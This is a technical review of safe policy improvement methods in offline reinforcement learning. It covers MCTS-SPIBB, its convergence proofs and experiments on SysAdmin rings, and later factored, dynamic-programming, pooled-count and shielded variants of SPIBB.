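Both new policies satisfy the constraint, but one is much worse than the baseline. A correct choice gains only 0.05, because the baseline already favours action 3, while a wrong choice loses 0.20. The search must be right 80% of the time to match the baseline on average.

A very short search can miss that target. Suppose each simulated run returns 1 or 0, and actions 3 and 4 return 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. After one visit to each, with ties broken at random, the search picks the wrong action 25% of the time, and the average value is 0.5875, slightly below the baseline's. After ten visits to each, it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Actions with closer values take more visits to tell apart. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.45, the search would still be wrong about 24% of the time after 100 visits to each action, although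 each mistake would lose much less value.

MCTS-SPIBB moves all the free probability to the leading action, however small its lead. A more cautious version could keep the baseline's probabilities until the lead exceeded the likely sampling error.

More simulations reduce only the error that comes from sampling the estimated model. If the logged records happen to make action 4 look better than action 3, a longer search will choose action 4 more reliably. SPIBB's threshold is supposed to make such misleading records unlikely.

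An unfinished search can also weaken SPIBB's guarantee. The permitted loss is a term for model errors minus the estimated improvement over the baseline. SPIBB's policy iteration starts from the baseline and never makes the policy worse in the estimated model, so the estimated improvement cannot be negative. A tree search that stops too early can choose a policy that is worse than the baseline even in the estimated model, which makes the estimated improvement negative and increases the permitted loss.

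### Convergence to SPIBB

Castellini and colleagues argue that MCTS-SPIBB is safe because, as the number of simulations grows, its policy approaches that of SPIBB, which has a proven safety guarantee. Their analysis consists of three theorems.

One theorem concerns a single node. In the example, the average payoff should approach

0.3 · μ₁ + 0.2 · μ₂ + 0.5 · μ*

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the long-run average payoffs of the rarely observed actions and μ* is that of the better well-observed action. The bias at the node is at most the biases of these three averages, weighted by the same probabilities, plus a term of order (ln m)/m for visits to the worse well-observed action.

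Another theorem extends this result to a tree of depth D by induction. With L rarely observed and K well-observed actions in each state, the bias at the root is of order

(L^D · K · D · ln m + L^D · K^D) / m

An action with a baseline probability of 1% receives only 1% of the simulations, so its bias may be 100 times as large. But its weight in the node's value is also 1%, which cancels the larger bias.

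For a fixed tree, the bias falls to zero as m grows. With four actions of each kind and a depth of 15, however, L^D · K^D is about 10^18, while there are only about 3.5 × 10^13 possible sequences of 15 actions.

The remaining theorem bounds how far the average payoff at a node is likely to differ from its expected value. For the example node, where payoffs range from 0 to 1, its formula gives a margin of 0.20 after 10,000 simulations, with a 5% chance of an overestimate larger than that. But the theorem applies only above a minimum number of simulations. Castellini and colleagues calculated this minimum as 5.03 × 10^63 for one state of a grid problem and 5.05 × 10^62 for one state of the seven-machine SysAdmin ring. Their experiments used between 100 and 10,000 simulations. They attribute the difference to the proof's crude estimate of how long the search needs to tell good actions from bad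 ones, and they hope to derive tighter bounds.

The proof takes its treatment of the well-observed actions from the 2006 analysis of UCT, so it has the same gap. It also assumes that average payoffs concentrate exponentially fast around their expected values, and justifies this with an inequality for independent payoffs, although it correctly describes the payoffs elsewhere as drifting while the search below them improves. This drift affects even the rarely observed actions, since UCT makes choices further down their branches. The proof also replaces the actual share of simulations that each kind of action receives with its long-run limit.

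The gap leaves the stated rate and the concentration bound without a valid proof, though MCTS-SPIBB may still converge. Even with a valid proof, the theorems would not guarantee safety after a finite number of simulations.

A different proof looks possible, because the constraint amounts to an extra random step. The planner picks a well-observed action, and with probability p a rarely observed action drawn according to the baseline replaces it. The constrained problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with altered transitions and rewards, and existing results for tree search apply to it. The theorem of Cömer and colleagues for random transitions should cover it if the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues replaces UCT's logarithmic one. Sparse sampling in the altered MDP would also have a finite bound that does not depend on the number of states, though the bound would be as impractically large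 as before.

There is no sign that this repair has been made. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, restates the convergence result. Its abstract mentions a fourth benchmark and a new dynamic programming method, SDP-SPIBB, but no corrected proof. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, an overview by Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli (2025), still describes the algorithm with the UCT rule.

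### Tests against SPIBB on small problems

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems that a moderate number of simulations is enough. Castellini and colleagues compared the two algorithms on grids of 9, 16 and 25 squares and on the seven-machine SysAdmin ring. For each problem, they created a baseline by adding random noise to an optimal policy, then generated 20 logs. Each grid log had 10,000 runs of 15 to 30 steps, and each SysAdmin log 5,000 runs of 15 steps. The threshold was 5 records for the grids and 50 for SysAdmin.

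They then computed both policies for every state and measured the difference between the policies' true values at the starting state. On every problem, the average difference shrank towards zero as the number of simulations per state rose from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000.

In the SysAdmin part of this test, SPIBB and MCTS-SPIBB had little room to differ. On average, only 13.4% of the eight actions in a state, or about one, were well observed. Both algorithms must keep the baseline's probabilities exactly in any state with fewer than two well-observed actions. The average implies about 137 well-observed state-action pairs in total, so the algorithms could depart from the baseline in at most 68 of the 128 states and necessarily agreed on the rest. Their agreement on the grids is more informative because 81% of actions there were well observed.

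The safety experiments used logs of different sizes, with between 2 and 10,000 runs for the 25-square grid and 5, 500 or 5,000 for the ring. There were again 20 logs of each size, with thresholds of 20 and 50 and 10,000 simulations per state. Plain optimisation in the estimated model did worse than the baseline on the smallest logs, although it beat MCTS-SPIBB in some other cases. SPIBB and MCTS-SPIBB performed almost identically and never fell below the baseline, either on average or in the worst three of the 20 logs. The pattern was the same with a threshold of 5.

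With the smallest dataset, the original settings forced MCTS-SPIBB to return the baseline on the ring, however good its search was. Five runs of 15 steps contain 75 records, so at most one state-action pair can reach the threshold of 50, and the policy cannot change in any state. The repeat with a threshold of 5 is a more useful test of the search.

Twenty logs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If a method did worse than the baseline on 10% of logs, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no failure in 20.

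Castellini and colleagues added MCTS-SPIBB to the Wet Chicken benchmark of Scholl and colleagues. This test had more repetitions, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm for each log size from 100 to 5,000 steps. With 1,000 simulations per decision, MCTS-SPIBB performed about as well as SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. This is the strongest evidence that the search can replace policy iteration, at least in a problem with 25 states.

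On larger Wet Chicken grids, the other algorithms ran out of memory above 60 × 60, while MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline on a 70 × 70 grid with a log of 500,000 steps. But that grid has only 4,900 states, which is small for dynamic programming, so the limit probably comes from how the software stores the problem. In the original SPIBB code, *spibb.py* inverts a square matrix with one row for each state-action pair. For a 60 × 60 grid with five actions, one such matrix takes 2.6 gigabytes, and the calculation needs several at once. A program that stored only the transitions in the log would have at most 500,000 entries to process in each sweep.

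### Rings of up to 35 machines

The main scaling experiment used rings of 4, 7, 10, 12, 13, 20 and 35 machines, with logs of 5,000 runs and a threshold of 5. The original SPIBB stopped at 10 machines on a 10-gigabyte laptop because the matrix in *spibb.py* takes 1 gigabyte for 10 machines and would take 23 gigabytes for 12. A version that used dynamic programming reached 12 machines.

MCTS-SPIBB ran on every ring. With 4,000 simulations, it took about 12 seconds per decision and achieved a higher average return than the baseline on the rings with 13, 20 and 35 machines. The largest ring has 34 billion states, which the search never has to list.

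Castellini and colleagues averaged each policy's return over 20 runs from the starting state. They also report that the average of the worst 15% of runs, or three of the 20, was better than the baseline's. These runs measure how well the policy handles chance machine failures, whereas safe policy improvement is a guarantee that few of the possible logs will lead to a bad policy. Testing that guarantee on the large rings would require many separate logs.

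The estimated model also makes the search easier than a true simulator of the 35-machine ring would, because most next states in the simulator would appear at most once. In the estimated model, a state-action pair with five records has at most five different successors, so the search can return to each of them hundreds of times and learn which actions to favour there. However, the estimated model gives every other successor zero probability.

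### One decision compared with a whole policy

In the scaling experiment, Castellini and colleagues timed different tasks for the two algorithms, computing a complete policy for SPIBB and making a single decision for MCTS-SPIBB. They justify this by arguing that an agent visits only a small part of a large state space, so making all the decisions in an episode usually takes far less time than computing a complete policy.

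Searching at each step is practical for short episodes. At 12 seconds per decision, a run of 15 steps takes three minutes. Running the search from every state to compute a complete policy would take about 27 hours for the 13-machine ring and about 13,000 years for the 35-machine ring. SPIBB computes its policy once and then looks up each action in a table, whereas the search must run again at every step. An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day might therefore prefer SPIBB if the ring is small enough for it.

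Some of those 12 seconds are avoidable. When the current state has fewer than two well-observed actions, the constraint already fixes the policy, so a program could draw an action from the baseline without searching.

The time per decision depends on the number of actions as well as the number of simulations, because MCTS-SPIBB creates an entry for every action when it adds a state to the tree. This is no problem with the 36 actions of the largest ring. In their overview, Bianchi and colleagues report on a different version of SysAdmin, in which each machine has its own agent that can activate it or do nothing, so the number of joint actions doubles with every machine. With 8 machines and 10,000 simulations, MCTS-SPIBB scored about 15 and the baseline about 13. With 24 machines there are 16.8 million joint actions, too many for MCTS-SPIBB to handle.

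### A threshold of five

Even a search that reproduced SPIBB's policy perfectly would have no useful guarantee in the scaling experiment, because the threshold was far too low. SPIBB's proof bounds the loss by an amount that depends on the threshold. For the 35-machine ring with γ = 0.9 and values no larger than 1, a threshold of 5 gives a bound of about 3.9 million, before subtracting the estimated improvement, while the largest possible loss is 2. For seven machines, the bound is about 250 with a threshold of 5 and 80 with a threshold of 50.

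Low thresholds are common in this field because researchers tune them by experiment. Nadjahi and colleagues, for example, chose 10 for random MDPs. Laroche and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, with a threshold large enough to ensure safety and small enough to allow improvement. The original code has one function that calculates the threshold from the theory and another that accepts any number.

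Five records can still be too few to reveal a common failure. When all the machines in the seven-machine ring are working and the administrator does nothing, the chance of a failure at the next step is about 30%, but there is a 17% chance that none of five records shows one. The program would then treat this state-action pair as well observed and plan as if doing nothing were perfectly safe. With 50 records, the chance that none shows a failure is less than one in ten million.

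In SysAdmin, a lower threshold gives the planner more freedom. With seven machines and 5,000 runs, 13.4% of actions were well observed at a threshold of 50, and 49% at a threshold of 5. The additional actions have 5 to 49 records, where the model is least reliable. The experiments suggest that the lower threshold works on these rings, but they do not show how it would perform where a misleading record does more harm.

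### Pairs with no data

Some state-action pairs have no records, so the estimated model has no transition probabilities for them. The search cannot avoid these pairs, because it must simulate rarely observed actions as often as the baseline takes them. The pseudocode of Castellini and colleagues draws the next state from the estimated model and has no rule for this case.

The original SPIBB code, used for comparison, does have a rule for state-action pairs with no records. In *modelTransitions.py*, their transition probabilities are all zero by default. According to a comment, such a pair then counts as terminal, with no reward afterwards, which also speeds up training. Two inactive alternatives remain in the code. One sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random, and the other keeps it in the same state, which the comment describes as the worst case in that environment. A tree search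 cannot draw a next state from a row of zeros, so it would have to end the simulation there to get the same effect.

The rule changes the apparent value of the actions that lead to an unrecorded action, but not the probability of the unrecorded action itself, which the constraint fixes. Suppose one well-observed action leads to a state worth 9, and another leads to a state worth 10, where the baseline takes an unrecorded action 20% of the time. If all the actions in the second state are equally good and all the reward comes later, the rule lowers that state's estimated value to 8. The planner then chooses the familiar state, which is cautious but earns slightly less reward.

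With negative rewards, the bias is reversed. If the two states were worth −9 and −10, the rule would raise the second to −8, and the planner would choose the worse state because the model ends there. SysAdmin has rewards of both signs, so an early end lowers a state's estimated value when most machines work and raises it when most have failed.

When the policy is in use, an option in *spibb.py* makes the agent follow the baseline for the rest of the episode after it takes an action for which the model has no data. This limits the consequences of such actions and fits the general idea of SPIBB, but the planner does not account for the switch when it estimates values.

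### Fewer actions open to change

Castellini and colleagues kept the log at 5,000 runs as the rings grew. If each run again had 15 steps, every log had 75,000 records. The third column below shows the average share of actions that were well observed, and the last column shows that share as a number of actions per state.

| Machines | Records per state-action pair | Share of actions well observed | Well-observed actions per state |
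|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 938 | 98% | 4.9 of 5 |
| 7 | 73 | 49% | 3.9 of 8 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 18% | 2.0 of 11 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 12% | 1.6 of 13 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 8.5% | 1.2 of 14 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 6.1% | 1.3 of 21 |
| 35 | 0.00000006 | 4% | 1.4 of 36 |

The shares of well-observed pairs for 20 and 35 machines cannot be averages over all states. With 75,000 records and a threshold of 5, at most 15,000 pairs can be well observed, which for 35 machines is about one pair in 82 million. The 4% presumably describes the states that appear in the log or that the agent visits. In other states, MCTS-SPIBB can only repeat the baseline.

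Much of the policy is fixed even in the states that these averages cover. The policy can change in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed. With 13 machines, the average is 1.2 well-observed actions per state, so at least 40% of the states have fewer than two. Castellini and colleagues recognise this effect and attribute the weaker performance on larger rings to the lower share of well-observed actions.

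It is unclear how the log for the large rings came to include more than one well-observed action per state. The hand-written baseline for these rings chooses at random only if all machines have failed. If it were followed strictly, the log would contain one action for almost every state, and SPIBB could change almost nothing. The other actions may come from ties between equally near machines, or from noise like that added to the baselines for the small rings. Either way, the improvement depends on how much the old routine varied, which someone with an existing log cannot control.

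A longer search does not help, because simulations add no records to the log. The seven-machine log has 73 records per state-action pair. Matching that for every pair in the 35-machine ring would take about 9 × 10^13 records, or 6 trillion runs. An agent that stays in a small part of the state space needs far fewer records, but the number of common situations still grows with the size of the ring.

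Part of the difficulty comes from counting every state separately. In the ring, a record of rebooting machine 12 when only machine 12 is down adds nothing to the count for rebooting machine 13 when only machine 13 is down, although the two situations differ only in numbering. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees for safe policy improvement mostly concern such tabular methods, which learn offline from a fixed log.

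## More room to improve on the baseline, 2023 to 2026

A log of 75,000 records contains plenty of information about each machine in the 35-machine ring, even though the ring has 1.24 trillion state-action pairs. A machine's next state depends only on whether it is working, whether each of its two neighbours is working, and whether the administrator reboots it. That gives 16 possible situations per machine, and every record adds one observation for every machine. On average, the log holds about 4,700 observations of each situation for each machine, however large the ring is.

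*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) adds this kind of counting to MCTS-SPIBB. The new algorithm extends a 2019 method by Simão and Spaan, which split the state into components but still relied on policy iteration and counted joint actions.

### Counting machine by machine

Suppose there are two machines, each with an agent that either activates it or waits. A machine's next state depends only on its own state and its agent's action. The log has 22 records from the state in which both machines work, and the threshold is 10.

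| Joint action | Records of the joint action | Records of machine 1's part | Records of machine 2's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both activate | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Only machine 1 activates | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Only machine 2 activates | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Both wait | 3 | 12 | 12 |

SPIBB uses the counts in the second column, where no joint action has 10 records, so it cannot change the policy in this state. Under the factored method, a joint action is well observed if every part of it reaches the threshold, and here all four qualify. Records from states in which the other machine has failed would raise the counts further.

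Factored counting also helps with baselines that hardly vary. If machines 12 and 20 are down and the baseline always reboots machine 12, a joint count has no records of any alternative. But the log probably has records of machine 12 staying down while the administrator reboots another machine, and of the administrator rebooting machine 20 on other occasions. Together, those records make "reboot machine 20" a well-observed action, even if nobody has taken it in this state.

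The factored model relies on an assumption that someone has to supply and that the count does not test. If the two machines in the table shared a power supply that tripped whenever both activated, the only evidence would be the single record of both activating. The factored model cannot represent such an interaction, so the method would still allow the joint action.

The formal guarantee still needs a great deal of data. With K components, the paper's threshold for component k is

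m = (2K² / e²) · log(|Q| · 2^d / δ)

where e is the permitted error in the next-state probabilities, |Q| is the total number of situations for all components, and d is the number of values that component k can take. The factor K² is there because the errors of the components add up. For the 35-machine ring, with γ = 0.9, a permitted loss of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and values no larger than 1, the threshold is about 4.2 billion observations of each situation. SPIBB needs 7.6 × 10^15 of each state-action pair. Covering all 16 situations of every machine would take at least 67 billion records, or more than 120,000 years at one record a minute.

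### Choosing a joint action

In the multi-agent version of SysAdmin, there are soon too many joint actions for a search to keep an average for each one. The factored algorithm approximates the value of a joint action by a sum over single agents and pairs of neighbours:

Q(a) = Σ Q_i(a_i) + Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j)

For a ring of 32 machines, the search then needs 192 estimates in each state instead of 4.3 billion. It updates them after every simulation, using a separate reward for each agent.

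Finding the joint action with the highest sum is a problem in itself. Max-Plus solves it by passing messages between neighbours. For each action a_j that agent j might take, the message from its neighbour i is

μ_ij(a_j) = the maximum over a_i of [Q_i(a_i) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j) + messages to i from its other neighbours]

After several rounds, the program gives each agent the action with the highest sum of its own value and its incoming messages. For example, suppose activating machine 1 is worth 2, activating machine 2 is worth 1, and activating both incurs a penalty of 3. If the actions were chosen separately, both machines would activate, for a total of 0. The message to machine 2 is 0 if it activates and 2 if it waits, so activating scores 1, waiting scores 2, and machine 2 waits. For machine 1, activating scores 2 and waiting scores 1, so it activates. This is the best joint action, with a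 total value of 2.

Max-Plus is guaranteed to find the best joint action only if the graph of neighbours has no cycles. In a cycle, messages can travel round and count the same payoff twice, although the method usually works well in practice. The alternative, variable elimination, removes agents one at a time, recording each agent's best action for every combination of its neighbours' actions. Once the last agent's action is chosen, it works backwards to choose the other agents' actions. The answer is exact on any graph, but the computation can grow exponentially if the graph is highly connected.

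To respect the baseline constraint, the algorithm draws a joint action from the baseline. If any part of it is rarely observed, the simulation takes it unchanged. Otherwise, Max-Plus or variable elimination replaces it with the best joint action made up entirely of well-observed parts. Joint actions with a rarely observed part therefore keep their baseline probabilities, and the algorithm never has to list them all.

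If even one machine's part of the baseline's joint action is rarely observed, the search must keep the whole joint action. If each part independently had a 5% chance of being rarely observed, the search could change the joint action 66% of the time with 8 machines, but only 19% of the time with 32.

The convergence proof has the same weaknesses as the proof for MCTS-SPIBB and requires further conditions. The value function must split into the sum above, Max-Plus must converge, and applying the exploration bonus to each agent separately must be valid. The paper acknowledges that whether the last condition holds is an open problem.

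### Results with up to 32 machines

Each machine in these tests is either good, faulty or dead, and either idle, loaded or finished with a task. The agents receive rewards for good machines that have finished a task. The factored search used 100 simulations per decision.

| Machines | Joint states | Joint actions | Searches that improved on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,561 | 16 | All |
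| 8 | 43 million | 256 | All, the factored versions by much more |
| 16 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 65,536 | Factored with Max-Plus, and MCTS-SPIBB by less |
| 24 | 8 × 10^22 | 16.8 million | Factored with Max-Plus only |
| 32 | 3.4 × 10^30 | 4.3 billion | Factored with Max-Plus only |

In the overview by Bianchi and colleagues, both factored versions scored about 22 with 8 machines, compared with about 15 for MCTS-SPIBB and 13 for the baseline. MCTS-SPIBB used 10,000 simulations there. In the 2024 paper it used 1,000 and scored 13.4, compared with about 12 for the baseline, so ten times as many simulations made little difference to its lead.

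Variable elimination was too slow with 16 machines. The paper attributes this to the method's exponential complexity, which is puzzling because the machines form a ring. Removing one machine from a ring leaves a smaller ring, so each step involves the actions of only three machines, or eight combinations, whatever the order of removal. The slowness may come from the implementation rather than the method.

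The safety tests compared the factored search with the same search without the baseline constraint. On a star-shaped network of 16 machines, where the baseline scored 21.2, the results were as follows:

| Runs in the log | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.9 | 37.1 |

The constraint prevented a loss when data were scarce and slightly reduced performance when they were plentiful. On a ring of 8 machines with a log of five runs, the constrained search averaged 13.1 and the unconstrained search averaged 10.9, which was below the baseline. These averages come from 100 runs of each policy, so they provide little evidence about the risk from an unlucky log, as with the tests of MCTS-SPIBB on large rings.

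In a second benchmark, drones deliver goods while avoiding collisions. Each drone has ten actions, so 16 drones have 10^16 joint actions, and the graph of neighbours changes as the drones move. The factored search with Max-Plus raised the average score from 457.7 to 655.6 with 8 drones and from 454.2 to 748.1 with 16.

### Dynamic programming over the log

The factored version's higher score with 8 machines could come from better counting or better search. SDP-SPIBB, the scalable dynamic programming method from Bianchi and colleagues' 2025 journal article, helps to separate the two. It solves the same constrained problem with ordinary joint counts but without simulations, so it has no sampling error from search. In Bianchi and colleagues' overview, it scored about 15 with 8 machines, as MCTS-SPIBB did. This suggests that MCTS-SPIBB was already close to the best that joint counting allowed,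 so most of the further gain to 22 probably came from the factored model and its larger counts.

The usual implementation of SPIBB loops over every combination of state, action, next state and next action, which takes time proportional to |S|²|A|². Most of those combinations never occur in the log and have zero probability in the estimated model. SDP-SPIBB simply skips them, so its running time depends on the size of the log.

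The 35-machine ring would need far less computation. A log of 5,000 runs of 15 steps contains at most 80,000 different states out of 34 billion, and at most 75,000 different transitions. With γ = 0.9, 200 sweeps are more than enough for convergence. They involve about 15 million transition updates, which a compiled program can do in about a second. The result covers every state in the log, and the policy follows the baseline in all other states. MCTS-SPIBB took about 12 seconds for a single decision on the large rings.

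This undermines much of the case for tree search under the baseline constraint. The search draws every next state from the estimated model, so its simulations never leave the states in the log. Dynamic programming can cover those states exactly, and the size of the full state space no longer affects either method. SDP-SPIBB also keeps SPIBB's guarantee without needing a proof that a search converges.

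Bianchi and colleagues describe the relevant pairs in two slightly inconsistent ways, as pairs with nonzero estimated transitions and as pairs that reach the threshold. A pair with one record fits only the first description. Leaving such pairs out would distort the values, because the agent will still take rarely observed actions as often as the baseline does.

Published evidence comparing the two methods directly is limited. In the overview, both improved on the baseline with 4, 8 and 16 machines and failed with 24 and 32. In the journal article's abstract, Bianchi and colleagues report that both methods made safe policy improvement significantly more scalable across four benchmarks, but do not rank the two.

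The way the algorithms work suggests that SDP-SPIBB should suit a log of moderate size and, like SPIBB, an organisation that makes many decisions. Search should have an advantage when the log is very large or keeps growing. With a billion records, a full sweep could take up to a billion updates, while 4,000 simulations would take about the same amount of computation as with a smaller log.

Factored counting also makes search useful again. A factored model can combine a failure of machine 3 from one record with a failure of machine 19 from another, so it predicts states that appear nowhere in the log. The number of such states grows exponentially with the number of machines, and dynamic programming over logged pairs does not cover them. The assumption that lets the planner depart more freely from the baseline therefore also restores the large state space that tree search was designed for.

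### A lower threshold for the same guarantee

Wienhöft and colleagues improved the proof for SPIBB without changing the algorithm. SPIBB's threshold grows with the number of states because an action might lead to any of them. The new proof replaces each action that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps.

For example, suppose ten records of an action lead five times to state x, three times to y and twice to z. The first step leads either to x, as in 5 of the 10 records, or to a second step. The second step leads to y or z, and 3 of the 5 remaining records went to y. Multiplying the 1/2 probability of not reaching x by 3/5 gives the original estimate of 3/10 for y. The extra steps have no rewards and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. They are needed only for the proof and don't have to be constructed in practice.

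With two outcomes per step, the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm shrinks to 4. The chain adds many states, which puts squares into the formula, but they have little effect there:

N∧ = (32·Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log(8|S|²|A|² / δ)

With the same settings as before, the thresholds for the SysAdmin rings are as follows:

| Machines | Visits per pair, SPIBB's original guarantee | Visits per pair, two-outcome proof |
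|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31.8 million | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 231 million | 7.6 million |
| 20 | 233 billion | 12.4 million |
| 35 | 7.6 × 10^15 | 19.4 million |

A second version models the uncertainty about each two-way split with a beta distribution, initially treating all probabilities as equally likely. It reduces the threshold by roughly another fifth for 7 machines and by less than a tenth for 35.

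Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data required is still infeasible. In their example, an MDP with 100 states and four actions needs more than 10 million records of each state-action pair. They say their method reduces the requirement of standard SPIBB by a factor of 10 at about that size, but for 100 states their formulas give about 100 million records for standard SPIBB and 21 million for their method, a factor of nearly 5.

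For the threshold of 5 that Castellini and colleagues used on the 35-machine ring, the new proof cuts the bound on the loss from 3.9 million to about 200. The largest possible loss is 2, so the bound still rules nothing out. It would fall below 2 only at about 49,000 records per pair, and a log of 75,000 records could contain only one pair with that many.

The better proof can still help in practice, because it justifies a lower threshold for the same nominal guarantee. On the seven-machine ring, a threshold of 10 now gives about the same bound as 50 did. Wienhöft and colleagues tested this on three problems with 25 to 376 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They chose a threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss it permitted, and ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that permitted the same loss. On a 25-square grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline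 with about half as much data.

These tests used SPIBB's policy iteration. MCTS-SPIBB could use the lower thresholds without changing its search, although its guarantee would still depend on convergence.

### Pooling records that share a probability

Factored counting ignores parts of the state that do not matter. A designer may also know that the same probability applies in many places. On a frozen lake, for instance, a person may slip with the same unknown probability on every square. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) let the designer label transitions with such shared parameters. Their version of SPIBB pools the records of all state-action pairs whose outcomes have the same set of labels, both to estimate the probabilities and to check the threshold.

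If 100 such pairs have three records each, each pair alone falls far short of a threshold of 200, but their pooled count of 300 lets them all pass. The designer needs to know only which probabilities are equal, not their values. In a SysAdmin ring of identical machines, pooling would combine the records of situations that differ only in how the machines are numbered.

Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. For each state, they calculate the value the agent can secure even if every random outcome is the worst possible, and the value each action could achieve if every outcome were the best possible. They remove any action whose best-case value is below the secured value. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but no records. Without this step, SPIBB has to keep taking an obviously bad action as often as the baseline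 does if the log has few records of it.

The experiments used five problems, a threshold of 200 and 1,024 logs of each size. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in two other problems, a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man, but had no effect on the remaining three. A more exact test for removable actions was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours to show that a single action on the grid could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

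Pooling made the worst results worse in three of the problems, because one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs. The pooled method therefore does not do at least as well as standard SPIBB on every log, although Engelen and colleagues argue that it is guaranteed to. Raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed the effect in rock-paper-scissors. Every loss stayed within the permitted margin, as Engelen and colleagues point out, but that margin was about 41 for a game of 20 rounds. If each round is worth one point, no policy could do that much worse than another.

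Their algorithm uses policy iteration, and they did not combine it with tree search. The combination looks straightforward, since a search could draw its next states from the pooled model and use the pooled counts for the constraint.

All these methods make better use of a fixed log, whereas Delgrange and colleagues study agents that can keep collecting data while they learn a model of their environment. They prove that restricting each update to a suitable neighbourhood of the current policy ensures steady improvement. Collecting new data avoids the limits of an old log, but an organisation has to be willing to run each intermediate policy.

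### A shield computed from the log

More data-efficient counting does not make a dangerous baseline safe. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a shield, which blocks actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Shields usually require an accurate model of the dangers, but they build this one from the log.

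The method first puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. For a state-action pair with n records, the margin on each side is

√(log(2/δ_T) / (2n))

where δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. It then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals and calculates, for each action, the chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks any action whose worst-case risk of failure exceeds a limit θ. It also applies to the baseline, whose blocked actions lose their probability to the allowed ones in equal shares. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline.

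The designer must specify the unsafe and target states and know which transitions are possible. Given this information, with high probability, every action the shield allows is within the risk limit in the true MDP, provided that each state has at least one action that passes the test.

Meeting that condition takes a lot of data. On an 8 × 8 frozen lake with three possible outcomes per move, an overall confidence of 90% requires about 120 records of a state-action pair before the margin falls to 0.2, the risk limit that Galesloot and colleagues used there. With three records, which is the threshold they used for SPIBB, the interval covers almost every probability from 0 to 1. When no action passes, the program allows the least risky action and others close to it in risk, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

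Like ConstrainedZero, the shield does not count risks already taken. Under a 20% limit, an agent could take an action with an immediate 5% risk of an accident ten times in a row, for a total risk of 40%.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones with small logs and about equally well with large ones. The clearest gain was in a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, where the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On the frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

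Some of this gain probably comes from the extra information rather than the log. The shielded methods used knowledge of which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible, while the standard methods did not. The improvement guarantee also now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original routine. If the shield blocks a risky action that earned high rewards, the new policy can satisfy the guarantee and still earn less than the original routine.

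Nobody appears to have combined this shield with MCTS-SPIBB. A search could easily skip blocked actions, but Galesloot and colleagues calculate the worst-case risks for every state in advance. That was feasible for 118,000 states. The 35-machine ring has 34 billion, so a combined method would first need a way to estimate the risks from the current state alone.
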